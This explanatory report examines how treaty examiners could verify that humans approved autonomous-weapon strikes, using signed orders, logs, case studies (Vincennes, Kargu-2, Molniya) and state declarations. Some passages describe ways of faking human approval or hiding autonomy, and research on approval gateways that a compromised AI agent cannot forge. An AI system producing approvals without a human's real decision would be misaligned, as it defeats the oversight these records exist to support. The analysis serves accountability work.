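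Digital signatures let a foreign examiner check which key signed an order without gaining any power to give orders, because the public key used to check a signature cannot create one. The examiner could confirm, for example, that key 7731 had signed order 93.

### From a used key to a human decision

A valid signature is weak evidence that a person decided. Suppose an honest army gets a valid signature for 98% of its strikes, because jamming and faults spoil the rest, while a cheating army stores the commander's key in its targeting software and gets one for 100%. An examiner who starts with even odds and then sees one valid signature should raise the estimated chance of cheating from 50% to 50.5% (1 ÷ 1.98).

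A signed order helps assign responsibility. Once a state has deposited its list of commanders' keys with a treaty organization, it can't easily claim that an order signed with one of those keys came from somebody else. If an officer says that the key was stolen, the state has to explain why it didn't cancel the key.

Officers may also share keys for convenience, with no intent to deceive. If six officers at a command post leave one officer's physical key in the reader all week because changing it takes a minute, the record will attribute every approval to that officer, who worked only one of the shifts. An examiner could spot this fairly easily, since a key used to sign orders at all hours for three days must have more than one user. The US Department of Defense recommends that an operator handing over an uncrewed system keep control until the next operator confirms having all the necessary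 data. If both signed the handover, the record would show who was in charge at each moment.

Formal delegation is less of a problem. A general can sign a statement that a captain may approve strikes in sector 4 until 18:00, and the captain's orders then carry both signatures. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how AI programs receive permission to act, recommends that each step in such a chain narrow the authority it passes on. It also describes an "attribution gap", in which a request carries valid credentials but nobody can trace it to a task that a human authorized. It argues that such requests are more dangerous than ones with no credentials, because they look legitimate. A strike order with a valid signature from a targeting server but none from an officer would be such a request.

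A drone could follow all of the Pentagon safety guide's recommendations about identifiers and separate messages without anyone having approved its target. Under the guide, the "command entity" must be a human, but the "control entity" that sends the arming and firing messages may be software. A weapon may fire with the software's consent if an operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand. The guide states a preference for keeping firing under human command, but in one of its examples the launch sequence itself counts as authorization to engage.

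Swarms make it harder to count the attacks made under an order. Suppose a commander signs one order that lets a swarm of 200 drones carry out up to 40 attacks in an area within half an hour. If every drone has a copy and jamming cuts the links between them, each can count only its own attacks, and the order could permit 8,000. The commander could instead issue 40 numbered permits, each allowing one specified drone to make one attack. The other 160 drones could scout or replace losses but could not attack.

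When one order issues 40 permits, the permits limit the number of attacks but add no human decisions. If the commander spent a minute on the order, each engagement got an average of 1.5 seconds of review, and the record should make this clear by showing one signature for all 40. To hide this, an army could have a program sign 40 separate orders, but it would have to space out the signatures, because 40 in one second could not each follow a separate human review.

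A commander who reads every order carefully may still sign something other than what the screen shows. The screen could show a tank, for example, while the order contains the coordinates of a bus. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examine the same problem for AI programs that ask permission before actions such as sending money. They argue that an approval adds protection only if a compromised program can't produce it, and only if it specifies exactly what the person is approving. In their reference defence, a separate gateway that the program cannot reach draws the approval screen from the stored command. The person's phone signs a hash of that command, and the gateway executes only that command.

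A commander's terminal could work the same way, drawing its map from the coordinates in the order instead of displaying a finished picture from the targeting software. The video would still come from the drone, so the commander would have to trust that the tank in the video is at those coordinates. Armies also can't simply buy such a system from the software industry. Pollishetty and Cargill looked at ten platforms for running AI programs and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify.

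### Physical keys, fingerprints, second signatures and video

Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 that operators and commanders carry physical keys containing their identity codes. The weapon would not work without the keys, and each person would be accountable for their own key at all times. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted an unmistakable action from the operator to start an engagement, and another to select the target if there was any ambiguity about it. Other proposals tie the approval more closely to a person's body or to a second person. Each makes cheating more awkward, but the owner of the equipment has a way round all of them:

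| Remedy | What it adds | How the owning state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical key with a button | Software elsewhere cannot copy the secret key or sign without a press | A small motor presses the button |
| Fingerprint or face scan | A link to one person's body, so colleagues cannot lend each other keys | The state controls the scanner and can program it to report a match |
| Second signature | One officer cannot approve a strike alone | The same program holds both keys, or the second officer signs everything |
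| Video of the operator | A visible person and a moment that examiners can compare with the log | An operator presses the control on cue |

Civilian systems already use the first two. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind the passkeys that are replacing passwords, describes a signed response as proof of the user's "presence and consent". That is reasonable for a bank login, because the customer wants to keep thieves out and has no reason to build a machine that presses the button, but a state under suspicion might have a reason to build one.

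The four remedies work better together. To fake an approval, an army would need two people's keys, a doctored scanner and an actor in front of the camera, and the technicians who set this up could reveal it. For large drones, that may make getting a real approval easier than faking one.

A second signature can also improve the decision itself, if the second officer judges the target independently. Suppose one officer approves 20% of the wrong targets that a machine recommends. If a second, equally accurate officer judges independently and both must sign, only 4% are approved. But if the second officer copies the first officer's answer four times out of five, about 17% are approved (0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)), which is close to the 20% with one signature. People in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment deferred to human analysts as well as to machines, so the second officer should probably sign without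 seeing the first officer's answer.

### Objections from the field

Signing an order adds very little delay. A 300-byte order with a 64-byte signature takes 0.3 seconds to send over a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second, and the drone can check it in far less time than that. Soldiers can reasonably object that signed orders take time, but most of the delay comes from the person who reads the order, so this is mainly an objection to having a human decision point at all. The signature does cause a long delay for submarines under water. Extremely low frequency radio can reach them but carries roughly one bit a minute, so a 512-bit signature would take eight and a half hours to arrive.

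Captured keys are a more serious worry. On a drone running PX4, the secret key sits on a memory card, and anyone who holds the card can read it. If a thousand drones share a key, an enemy who recovers one drone can sign commands for the rest. Digital signatures remove this danger because the drone carries only public keys. The enemy could still capture a commander's physical key, so its chip should require a PIN and lock after a few wrong attempts. Headquarters would also cancel the key, but a drone that had lost contact would not receive the cancellation. That is a good reason to issue keys that expire after, say, 12 hours.

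Armed forces also fear for the people named in the records, since a leaked list of drone commanders would help an enemy find them or their families. Orders could therefore carry pseudonyms such as "key 7731", while the state keeps the list of names and deposits a hash of it. Examiners could still see that one key had approved 400 strikes in a night. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) goes further and proposes a way to prove that a request satisfied a policy without revealing private details. For a weapon, those details might include the commander's rank and unit.

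Pseudonyms also give a state a new way to cheat. One overworked officer could hold ten of them and appear in the records as ten officers who each took proper care, or a program could hold all ten. The treaty organization might ask to meet the holders of a few randomly chosen keys in private and have them sign a test message. That would show that those people exist and can use their keys, but not that they used them on the night under investigation.

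The most awkward objection is that a weapon that needs a signed order is useless when jamming cuts the link. The usual answer is to sign the order in advance and add an expiry time. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a similar idea from the US directive on autonomous weapons: a weapon should complete its engagements within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request further human input. A drone that has lost its link can't request input, so it would have to stop.

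An order's expiry time is difficult to choose. In five minutes, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be five kilometres away, and the drone has to find it again by itself. In thirty seconds the truck can travel only 500 metres, but an order with that limit might expire before the drone arrived. The drone also needs a clock that nobody can turn back. Otherwise, an enemy could revive an expired order by forging satellite navigation signals, or an army could turn back the clock to reuse an old approval.

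*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) takes approval in advance much further. It proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients specify what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would prepare and sign the directive for weapons that act too fast, too slowly or in too large a swarm for a person to follow. The commander would first work through simulations with lawyers and technical experts, slowing down fast battles and speeding up slow patrols until a human could judge each decision. The directive would cover the permitted types of mission, the assumed terrain and weather, the commander's attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the weapon must keep.

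The planning could leave far better evidence of human thought than a 20-second approval does. An examiner could see which simulations the commander watched, for how long, and what the commander changed as a result. Devitt does not set legal limits for such directives and leaves their contents to each state. If a directive permitted attacks on any hostile radar in an area for a week, the examiner might find 40 hours of careful preparation but nobody who had chosen the radar that the weapon destroyed on the sixth day.

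## Reviewing an attack after it has happened

Three kinds of reviewer can try to establish whether a person decided on an attack. The attacking state can question its crew and review its recordings and orders. An international body with that state's cooperation can see whatever the state agrees to share, visit the site and hear witnesses. Outsiders without that cooperation have the wreckage, videos of the attack, its timing and perhaps some intercepted radio traffic, but usually nothing from inside the command post. The December 2025 draft from Geneva relied only on the attacking state's "internal mechanisms".

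### The Vincennes tapes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and got no answer to their radio warnings. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the aircraft, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board. An authorized human had clearly given the command, so the dispute was about the information he had acted on.

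The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar to its weapons, had stored its data on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia, where engineers reconstructed the flight second by second. Their results, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contradicted several members of the crew:

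| | What crew members reported | What the tapes recorded at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet and climbing |
| Speed | About 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A code that Iranian F-14s used | An ordinary code of the type airliners use |

Investigators traced one person's memory of an altitude of 7,800 feet to a real reading, taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the airliner fell towards the sea.

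Later that day the ship's crew was still reporting to its commanders that the aircraft had been descending. Officials at first told the public the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*. The aircraft had not descended, but without the ship's data tapes, investigators would have had several apparently sincere witnesses saying that it had. The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had seen the aircraft climbing, but investigators had no data tapes from that ship.

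### What the tapes left open

One operator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the console should have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone under stress who is already sure of an attack unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. The investigators also thought the operator might have confused the aircraft's range with its altitude.

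*The Fog of War*, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, explains the error differently. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, which the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The 1988 chronology records an operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, when it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed crew members remembered for the airliner. The investigators' published opinions do not make this connection, and they ruled out one type of mix-up between tracks on the data link. The tapes are therefore consistent with either a stressed operator misreading a screen or an operator giving a sensible answer about the wrong aircraft.

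Another gap in the record concerns the supposed F-14 signal. According to the investigators, an operator had probably left a separate receiver pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and it picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The ship's main system never attached that signal to the airliner, so the recorded track is accurate but omits a reading that helped persuade the crew they were facing a fighter.

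The engineers also could not recover what Rogers and two senior officers had done at their consoles, because the display system did not allow it. Investigators had to rely on testimony for what these officers had looked at. Rogers was busy with the gunboats and depended mainly on spoken reports from an air-defence adviser, who passed on a report of a descent without checking the console in front of them. An engagement log would therefore need to record the voice circuits as well as radar data and the commander's screen, or it would miss much of the basis for a decision like this one.

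Even a perfect log could not have shown whether the false report changed the outcome. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the adviser's last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and ignoring warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

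### Who controlled the findings

The United States collected the tapes, analysed them and decided what to publish. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, worked for the same regional command as the forces that had fired. Crist wanted to send the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. In the published version, blank brackets replace names and whole findings, and most of the section on the rules of engagement is missing, so readers cannot check the conclusion that Rogers acted within those rules.

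The finding that the airliner was climbing is still believable because it contradicted the Navy's own crew and the government's first public account, and a government has little reason to invent evidence against itself. The rest of the report is harder to judge from outside, particularly the opinion that no American was negligent and that Iran shared responsibility. Iran had no way to test the tapes, although a hash deposited on the day of the attack would at least have shown that nobody had altered them since.

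The American investigators also lacked evidence. They had asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorder, the wreckage and the passenger list, but these were not available. At Iran's request, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, opened its own inquiry. An outside body can in principle combine the two sides' evidence if both hand it over.

### When the attacker has to cooperate

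States have given international inspectors stronger powers by treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another party's territory, and that party has no right to refuse. The host must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can limit what they see to protect secrets. No party had used this power by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and it may face a similar demand in return.

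Investigators confirmed the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria with the help of soil samples, victims' blood and munition fragments. An attacker cannot easily remove chemical traces from the ground. A human decision leaves no such traces, so anyone investigating it depends much more on the attacker's records, which the attacker can withhold.

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission seems designed for such cases. Established in 1991 under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, it investigates alleged serious violations of the law of war. But it can investigate only with the consent of the states involved, given either in advance or for the particular case. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, and Russia withdrew its advance consent in 2019.

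The commission did not open its first investigation until 2017, after an explosion killed a paramedic travelling with international ceasefire monitors in eastern Ukraine. Two years earlier, an American aircraft had attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the charity had asked the commission to investigate. The commission offered its services, but the American and Afghan governments did not accept. The US military instead published a redacted version of its own investigation.

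The commission also keeps its findings confidential unless all parties to the conflict ask it to publish them. This could encourage an army to open its engagement logs, since an embarrassing finding might stay private, but the public might never learn whether a human had made the decision to attack.

Investigators can reach some conclusions without the attacker's records, as the UN mission did about the school in Minab. But they would need evidence from inside the American command to establish who had reviewed that target and how carefully.

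When a state refuses to cooperate, one remedy is to presume a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions this option and cites nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent. Whether the presumption is fair depends on how often innocent states would refuse. Suppose that 95% of violators would withhold a recording, and so would 60% of innocent states, because the video would reveal how good their cameras are. An examiner who starts at a 50% chance of a violation should then raise that estimate to only 61% after a refusal (0.95 ÷ 1.55). If only 5% of innocent states would refuse, the estimate should rise to 95%. A treaty could therefore use the presumption fairly only if innocent states could cooperate without revealing much.

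### Clues that outsiders can collect

Kallenborn proposes looking for evidence that a state is using or has used autonomous weapons in combat, which does not require the state's cooperation. Arms control has traditionally monitored production and purchase, but anyone with basic programming skills can build a simple autonomous weapon. Armies lose huge numbers of drones, so investigators can collect them and read any flight logs, images and code that survive. Training, published doctrine and intercepted orders could support or weaken the case. Kallenborn does not expect this to deter all use, but hopes it would discourage the worst uses.

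Most of the clues also have a more innocent explanation:

| Clue | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A flight log in which the drone changes target | Software chose the new target | An operator sent a command that the log did not store |
| Code that recognizes vehicles | The drone could find its own targets | The code only steered it to a target an operator had marked |
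| No receiver for commands | Nobody directed the drone after launch | A person entered fixed coordinates beforehand |
| A reaction too fast for a person | Software made that move | A person had already chosen the target |
| More simultaneous attacks than operators could direct | Nobody judged each target | Planners had chosen the targets earlier |

Like Gubrud, Kallenborn regards the lack of a command receiver as evidence of autonomy. But a traditional cruise missile may also lack one, so investigators would need further evidence, such as object-recognition code, to show that software chose the target.

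### Two hundred attacks in a minute

Suppose sensors detect 200 attacks in 60 seconds by a unit with 10 operators. Each operator would have had to direct 20 attacks, which leaves 3 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to press a control, but hardly enough to check what is on the screen.

Outsiders will seldom know how many operators reviewed the targets in an attack, but investigators can calculate how many the attacking state would have needed. If there were 200 attacks in a minute, 100 operators could have spent 30 seconds on each decision. If a person needs at least 20 seconds to examine a target, the state would have needed at least 67 operators working at once. A state that says its operators approved every target during that minute should be able to show that it had that many.

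A military accused of letting its drones choose their own targets could reply that its officers had approved the targets earlier. If 200 drones hit 200 electricity transformers in the same minute, planners may have studied each transformer for weeks and loaded its coordinates before launch. Calculating whether officers had time to approve each strike is useful only for targets that nobody could have picked in advance, such as trucks that set off while the drones were already in the air. Observers would have to track the trucks as well as the drones. If several drones turned to follow trucks that had left the road, a pre-programmed route could not explain it.

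Reaction times also need careful interpretation. People take about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, and longer to recognize a vehicle. Suppose a drone is diving at a truck when another drone destroys the truck, and a tenth of a second later the first drone turns towards a different one. Software must have made that switch, although a person might have listed both trucks as targets beforehand. If the drone had instead swerved to stay on its original truck, the same speed would be evidence only of automatic steering.

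### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, in fighting near Tripoli the year before, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives onto its target, either under an operator's control or by steering itself with a camera. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage and some of the reactions to it.

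The word "or" leaves open which weapons hunted people, and "programmed" describes what a weapon could do, not what it did in a particular attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Many news outlets nevertheless took the passage to mean that a machine had hunted people by itself for the first time.

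Experts read the passage differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used AI to find targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but said nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. Howitzers and long-range rockets were firing in the same battle, so it was hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon. Kallenborn later reported that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency had denied any autonomous use of the Kargu-2 there but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it.

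The passage contains no flight log, code or timing that could show which of these readings is correct. Examining a captured Kargu-2 in good condition might not have settled the question either, because the drone has both modes. Investigators would have needed a log showing which mode the drone was in during the attack.

### Drones recovered in Ukraine

In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian attack drone called the V2U. It contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run AI programs. It also had a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which could let a pilot fly it by video, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2025). Because the drone had parts suited to both autonomous operation and remote control, the hardware could not show whether a person or the software had chosen the target on any particular flight.

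Calibre Defence, a defence news site, adds a practical reason for caution. Well-trained software could recognize a howitzer or an armoured vehicle, but both armies also move troops in civilian vehicles, which would be very difficult to identify as targets unless the drone detected uniformed soldiers getting in.

The evidence was much better after an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the case for the *New York Times* in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to Meduza (2026), investigators had examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

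Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that they also found a Jetson Orin with unencrypted files and object-recognition code that was still readable. The files included pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the software was trained to recognize and attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station, and the software then chose a target on its own in the last part of the flight. It had reportedly learned to recognize propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached one.

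The missing antennas and the code together strongly suggest that no person approved the final target. Some doubt remains because part of the evidence comes from other drones of the same type. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* also describes a recovered Molniya as having no "visible" control antenna. An antenna can be inside a drone's body, so before ruling one out, examiners should trace the wiring and look for a receiver.

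Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. But according to The Insider, people had picked the petrol station. If the target was the whole station, a human chose it and the software only decided where to hit it, but if each tank was a separate target, the software made the choice. Investigators cannot tell from the wreckage which description matches the order. The published findings also don't show who picked the station, how recent their pictures of it were, or whether they expected civilians to be there.

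All this evidence also came through Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its products, but photographs can't show whether the files on it are genuine. Ukraine could let a neutral laboratory copy the computer's memory and publish a hash of the copy, but that would not prove that the files had been on the drone when it flew.

The computer alone, like any AI chip, is weak evidence. *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) reported the same module in a cruise missile and said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. By November the module had been found in several types of Russian drone and missile, according to *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (Militarnyi, 2026).

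Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample of drones. A drone that hits its target blows itself up, so the readable ones are mostly those that missed, crashed or were shot down. A state could distort the sample further by fitting self-destruct charges only to its autonomous drones. Suppose 500 autonomous and 500 remotely operated drones come down, and the charges destroy 90% of the autonomous ones. Investigators would find 50 autonomous drones among 550 and might conclude that only 9% of the fleet was autonomous, when half of it was.

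Encryption would be an even simpler defence. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could read the drone's files because nobody had encrypted them. The next version could encrypt its files and keep the decryption key in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. Examiners would still find a camera, a computer and no antenna, but they could not read the code that distinguished the drone from a missile with fixed coordinates.

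## What states could declare, and who could vouch for it

Governments could simply tell each other how their people control their weapons. A declaration is a statement by a state about its own weapons, rules or practice, given to other states or to the public. Declarations need no new hardware and no inspectors, so governments could start exchanging them within months. Their value depends on whether anybody could catch a false one, which varies a lot with the subject:

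| Subject | Example | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | "Humans remain responsible for the use of force" | Almost nothing, since nearly any practice fits |
| National rules and approval procedures | The text of US Directive 3000.09 | The wording and any changes to it, but not whether units obey |
| Method of legal weapon review | Which software changes require a new review | Whether the declared reviews keep pace with the declared changes |
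| Weapon types and their control modes | "This drone is remotely operated only" | Size, armament and rough numbers; one captured drone could disprove "only" |
| Engagements by mode | "1,180 on an operator's command, 60 autonomous" | The total, roughly, from wreckage and videos; the split only from engagement logs |

An army could truthfully promise that humans remain responsible whether its officers spend 20 seconds or an hour on each target.

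A state could usefully declare its method of legal review. Suppose it declares that every change to a drone's target recognition requires a new review, then reports 40 changes and two reviews in a year. Other states would know it had broken its own rule without seeing any code.

One captured drone with working code for attacking by itself would be enough to disprove the claim that a drone is "remotely operated only". The claim is practically impossible to confirm, because even if a hundred captured drones had no such code, an update could add it the following week. An admission that a drone can attack by itself is believable without much checking, because a state gains little by inventing it, except perhaps to frighten a rival.

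### A model entry for one drone type

Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs of their remotely operated weapons and data on their size. An entry for the K4, an invented drone, could go further:

| Item | Entry | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Four photographs | Compare them with drones at exercises and with wreckage |
| Size and armament | Wingspan 6 metres, 180 kilograms, two missiles | Measure one |
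| Number and location | 240 at three named bases | Count them |
| Modes in the software | Remote command; autonomous attack on armoured vehicles | Examine captured drones for an undeclared mode |
| Normal mode | Remote command | No direct check |
| Who may permit autonomous attacks | A brigade commander, in writing | Authorization records, interviews or leaked orders |
| Limits on autonomous attacks | 30 minutes, 25 square kilometres, two engagements | Read the settings file, if the state opens it |
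| Last legal review | 14 February, after a change to target recognition | Ask for a redacted copy |
| Engagements last year | 310 by remote command, 12 autonomous | Audit the engagement logs |

Inspectors could confirm the appearance, size and number of the K4 drones in an afternoon, but they would not learn from this who decides when the drones attack.

### Why counting tanks is easier

Altmann takes two European arrangements as models. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Under the Vienna Document of the same year, participating states tell each other every year what forces they have and invite observers to large exercises, but the document sets no limits. The information they exchange includes photographs of each type of weapon and, for tanks and similar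 vehicles, the gun's calibre and the unladen weight. The CFE Treaty is now defunct, but the Vienna Document was still valid when Altmann wrote in 2024.

CFE inspectors needed each state's declared figures to check whether it had exceeded its limits. The Vienna Document is meant only to prevent surprises, so a state may declare any number of tanks as long as the number is true. A ban on autonomous weapons would need something closer to the CFE model, but the text the experts adopted in Geneva lets states own such weapons, so a Vienna-style exchange would fit it better.

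Suppose a state declares 31 tanks at a base and inspectors come to count them. The CFE Treaty defined a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and having a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and no army can quickly convert a lorry into one. A hidden 32nd tank needs a shed, fuel and a crew, and a satellite may photograph it on its way to the shed.

Some armoured vehicles posed a problem similar to that of the drone with two settings. They shared a troop carrier's chassis and outward appearance but served another purpose, such as carrying radios. CFE inspectors could look inside to see whether an infantry squad would fit. Inspectors who looked inside a K4 would find the same computer whichever mode the drone was in. A single false entry about modes would also misdescribe all 240 drones.

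Another reason yearly figures suit drones badly is that armies at war lose and replace small drones by the thousand, while a list of tanks stays roughly right for a year in peacetime. An exchange of yearly figures would work best for large drones that fly many missions.

### Are declarations cheap talk?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice to send, commits the sender to nothing, and nobody can check it. Declarations of human control seem to fit this description. A state wants others to believe that its officers decide on every attack, whether they do or its drones choose their own targets. Both kinds of state therefore declare human control, so the declaration doesn't help others tell them apart.

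The argument holds only if lying carries no penalty. Suppose a government values secret autonomous attacks at 10 points and would lose 100 points in allies and trade if it were exposed as a liar. It would then expect to gain from lying only if the chance of exposure were below 10%.

A false declaration about tanks was likely to be exposed. When the Soviet Union first supplied its CFE data, it left out the equipment of several army divisions it had transferred to the navy's coastal defences. Western governments objected and held up ratification until Moscow agreed in 1991 to make up for the missing equipment. They could do this because Moscow had declared specific numbers.

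Specific declarations about drones would give inspectors and journalists claims to test against evidence. If Russia had declared the Molniya drone "remotely operated only", the object-recognition code that investigators found after the attack in Zaporizhzhia would have been evidence of a false declaration as well as of a dangerous weapon. A cautious government could protect itself by declaring that all its drones can operate either remotely or autonomously. Turkey's defence industry agency took roughly this position on the Kargu-2 in Libya, admitting that the drone could operate autonomously but denying that it had been used that way. Only a declaration of which mode was used in engagements would close this loophole, and checking it would require engagement logs.

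Declarations can also bind officials at home. A colonel who receives an improper order can point to a published rule, and a minister who wants to drop the rule has to do so in the open. How much this helps depends on the rule. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A commander can judge the situation, release a weapon that picks its own targets, and still comply fully with the directive. The administration can also rewrite the directive, as President Trump ordered in June. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would put the phrase into law, as Liang reported, and then only Congress could remove it.

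States could back up their declarations by opening exercises to foreign observers, which Altmann would make mandatory. Crews would follow the rules more carefully than usual while being watched, but observers would still learn how many operators a unit has and how long each takes over a target. Investigators could later use those figures to judge whether the unit had time to approve every target in a real battle. Observers could also ask to place a few decoys, such as a bus among the tanks, and see whether the crew refuses to attack it. The Vienna Document requires invitations only for exercises with thousands of troops or hundreds of tanks, so drone units would need a much lower threshold.

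Finally, some declarations are credible because both sides gain from the truth. A navy whose guns automatically shoot down incoming missiles has good reason to tell foreign pilots how close they can safely fly, but no such reason to tell them about drones that hunt trucks.

### How often states agree to oversight

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies it. At the third, the parties can only raise concerns with each other, and at the lowest there is no oversight. The lowest level was the most common, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40%. An exchange of drone entries without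 inspections would reach the second level, self-reporting.

The team also found that new agreements with independent checks have become less common. States concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026.

The team did this work quickly, at a two-day research event in April 2026 with about 60 participants, and they do not explain how they decided borderline cases. They also gave every agreement equal weight, whether it bound two states or nearly all of them. They call the lack of oversight a fragile political choice, but some agreements may not have needed oversight. The one from 1817 is presumably the Rush–Bagot agreement, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, where people could see them from the shore. The 40% figure therefore shows that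 states often do without formal checks, but it is weak evidence that they would do so for something as hard to see as a software setting.

### The record of voluntary measures

In 2023 the United States launched the best-known attempt at a common voluntary standard, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states endorsed it. They agreed to release appropriate information about how they were carrying it out, but each state decided what was appropriate. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

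A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The A Coruña text had 20 points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. Although the text was not binding, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it, and the United States and China did not, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible use but fear falling behind their rivals.

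The 50 refusals count against the cheap-talk argument, because if signing had no consequences, everyone should have signed. Some governments apparently expected the text to constrain them, or at least to embarrass them later. Their relations with Washington may have mattered as much, since officials also mentioned uncertainty about transatlantic alliances, so a missing signature is weak evidence of how a country controls its drones.

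Votes at the United Nations provide even less information. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that on 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar text a year earlier, voted no along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It argued that the resolution could lead to centralized global control of a critical technology. A resolution on AI in nuclear command passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. China voted for the general resolution, which committed it to little, because the text mainly urged states to address the subject and arranged a three-day meeting.

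At that meeting, in Geneva in June 2026, participants discussed several non-binding options, including information exchanges, but reached no consensus (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The United States did not attend, and Russia opposed any binding measures. Just Security reports that most states wanted a permanent UN process, and that some wanted it to focus on practical topics such as confidence-building measures, which include the Vienna Document.

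Willing states could start without the others. Wan and colleagues recommend the method used for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, in which a group of governments left the consensus talks, set a deadline and allowed voting. 111 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar group could exchange entries like the one for the K4 and resolve the practical problems. But its members would mostly be reassuring each other, because the countries whose drones worry them would probably not join.

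### Legislators, inspectors general and whistleblowers

Some people inside a country can see far more than any foreign inspector. In the United States, the defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. A yearly report on autonomous weapons was first due by 31 December 2025 and is required until the end of 2029 (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the report must list the systems that officials have approved, rejected or exempted from review, and those still under review, with dates. A newer law requires notice of each exemption within 30 days, including the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA's summary.

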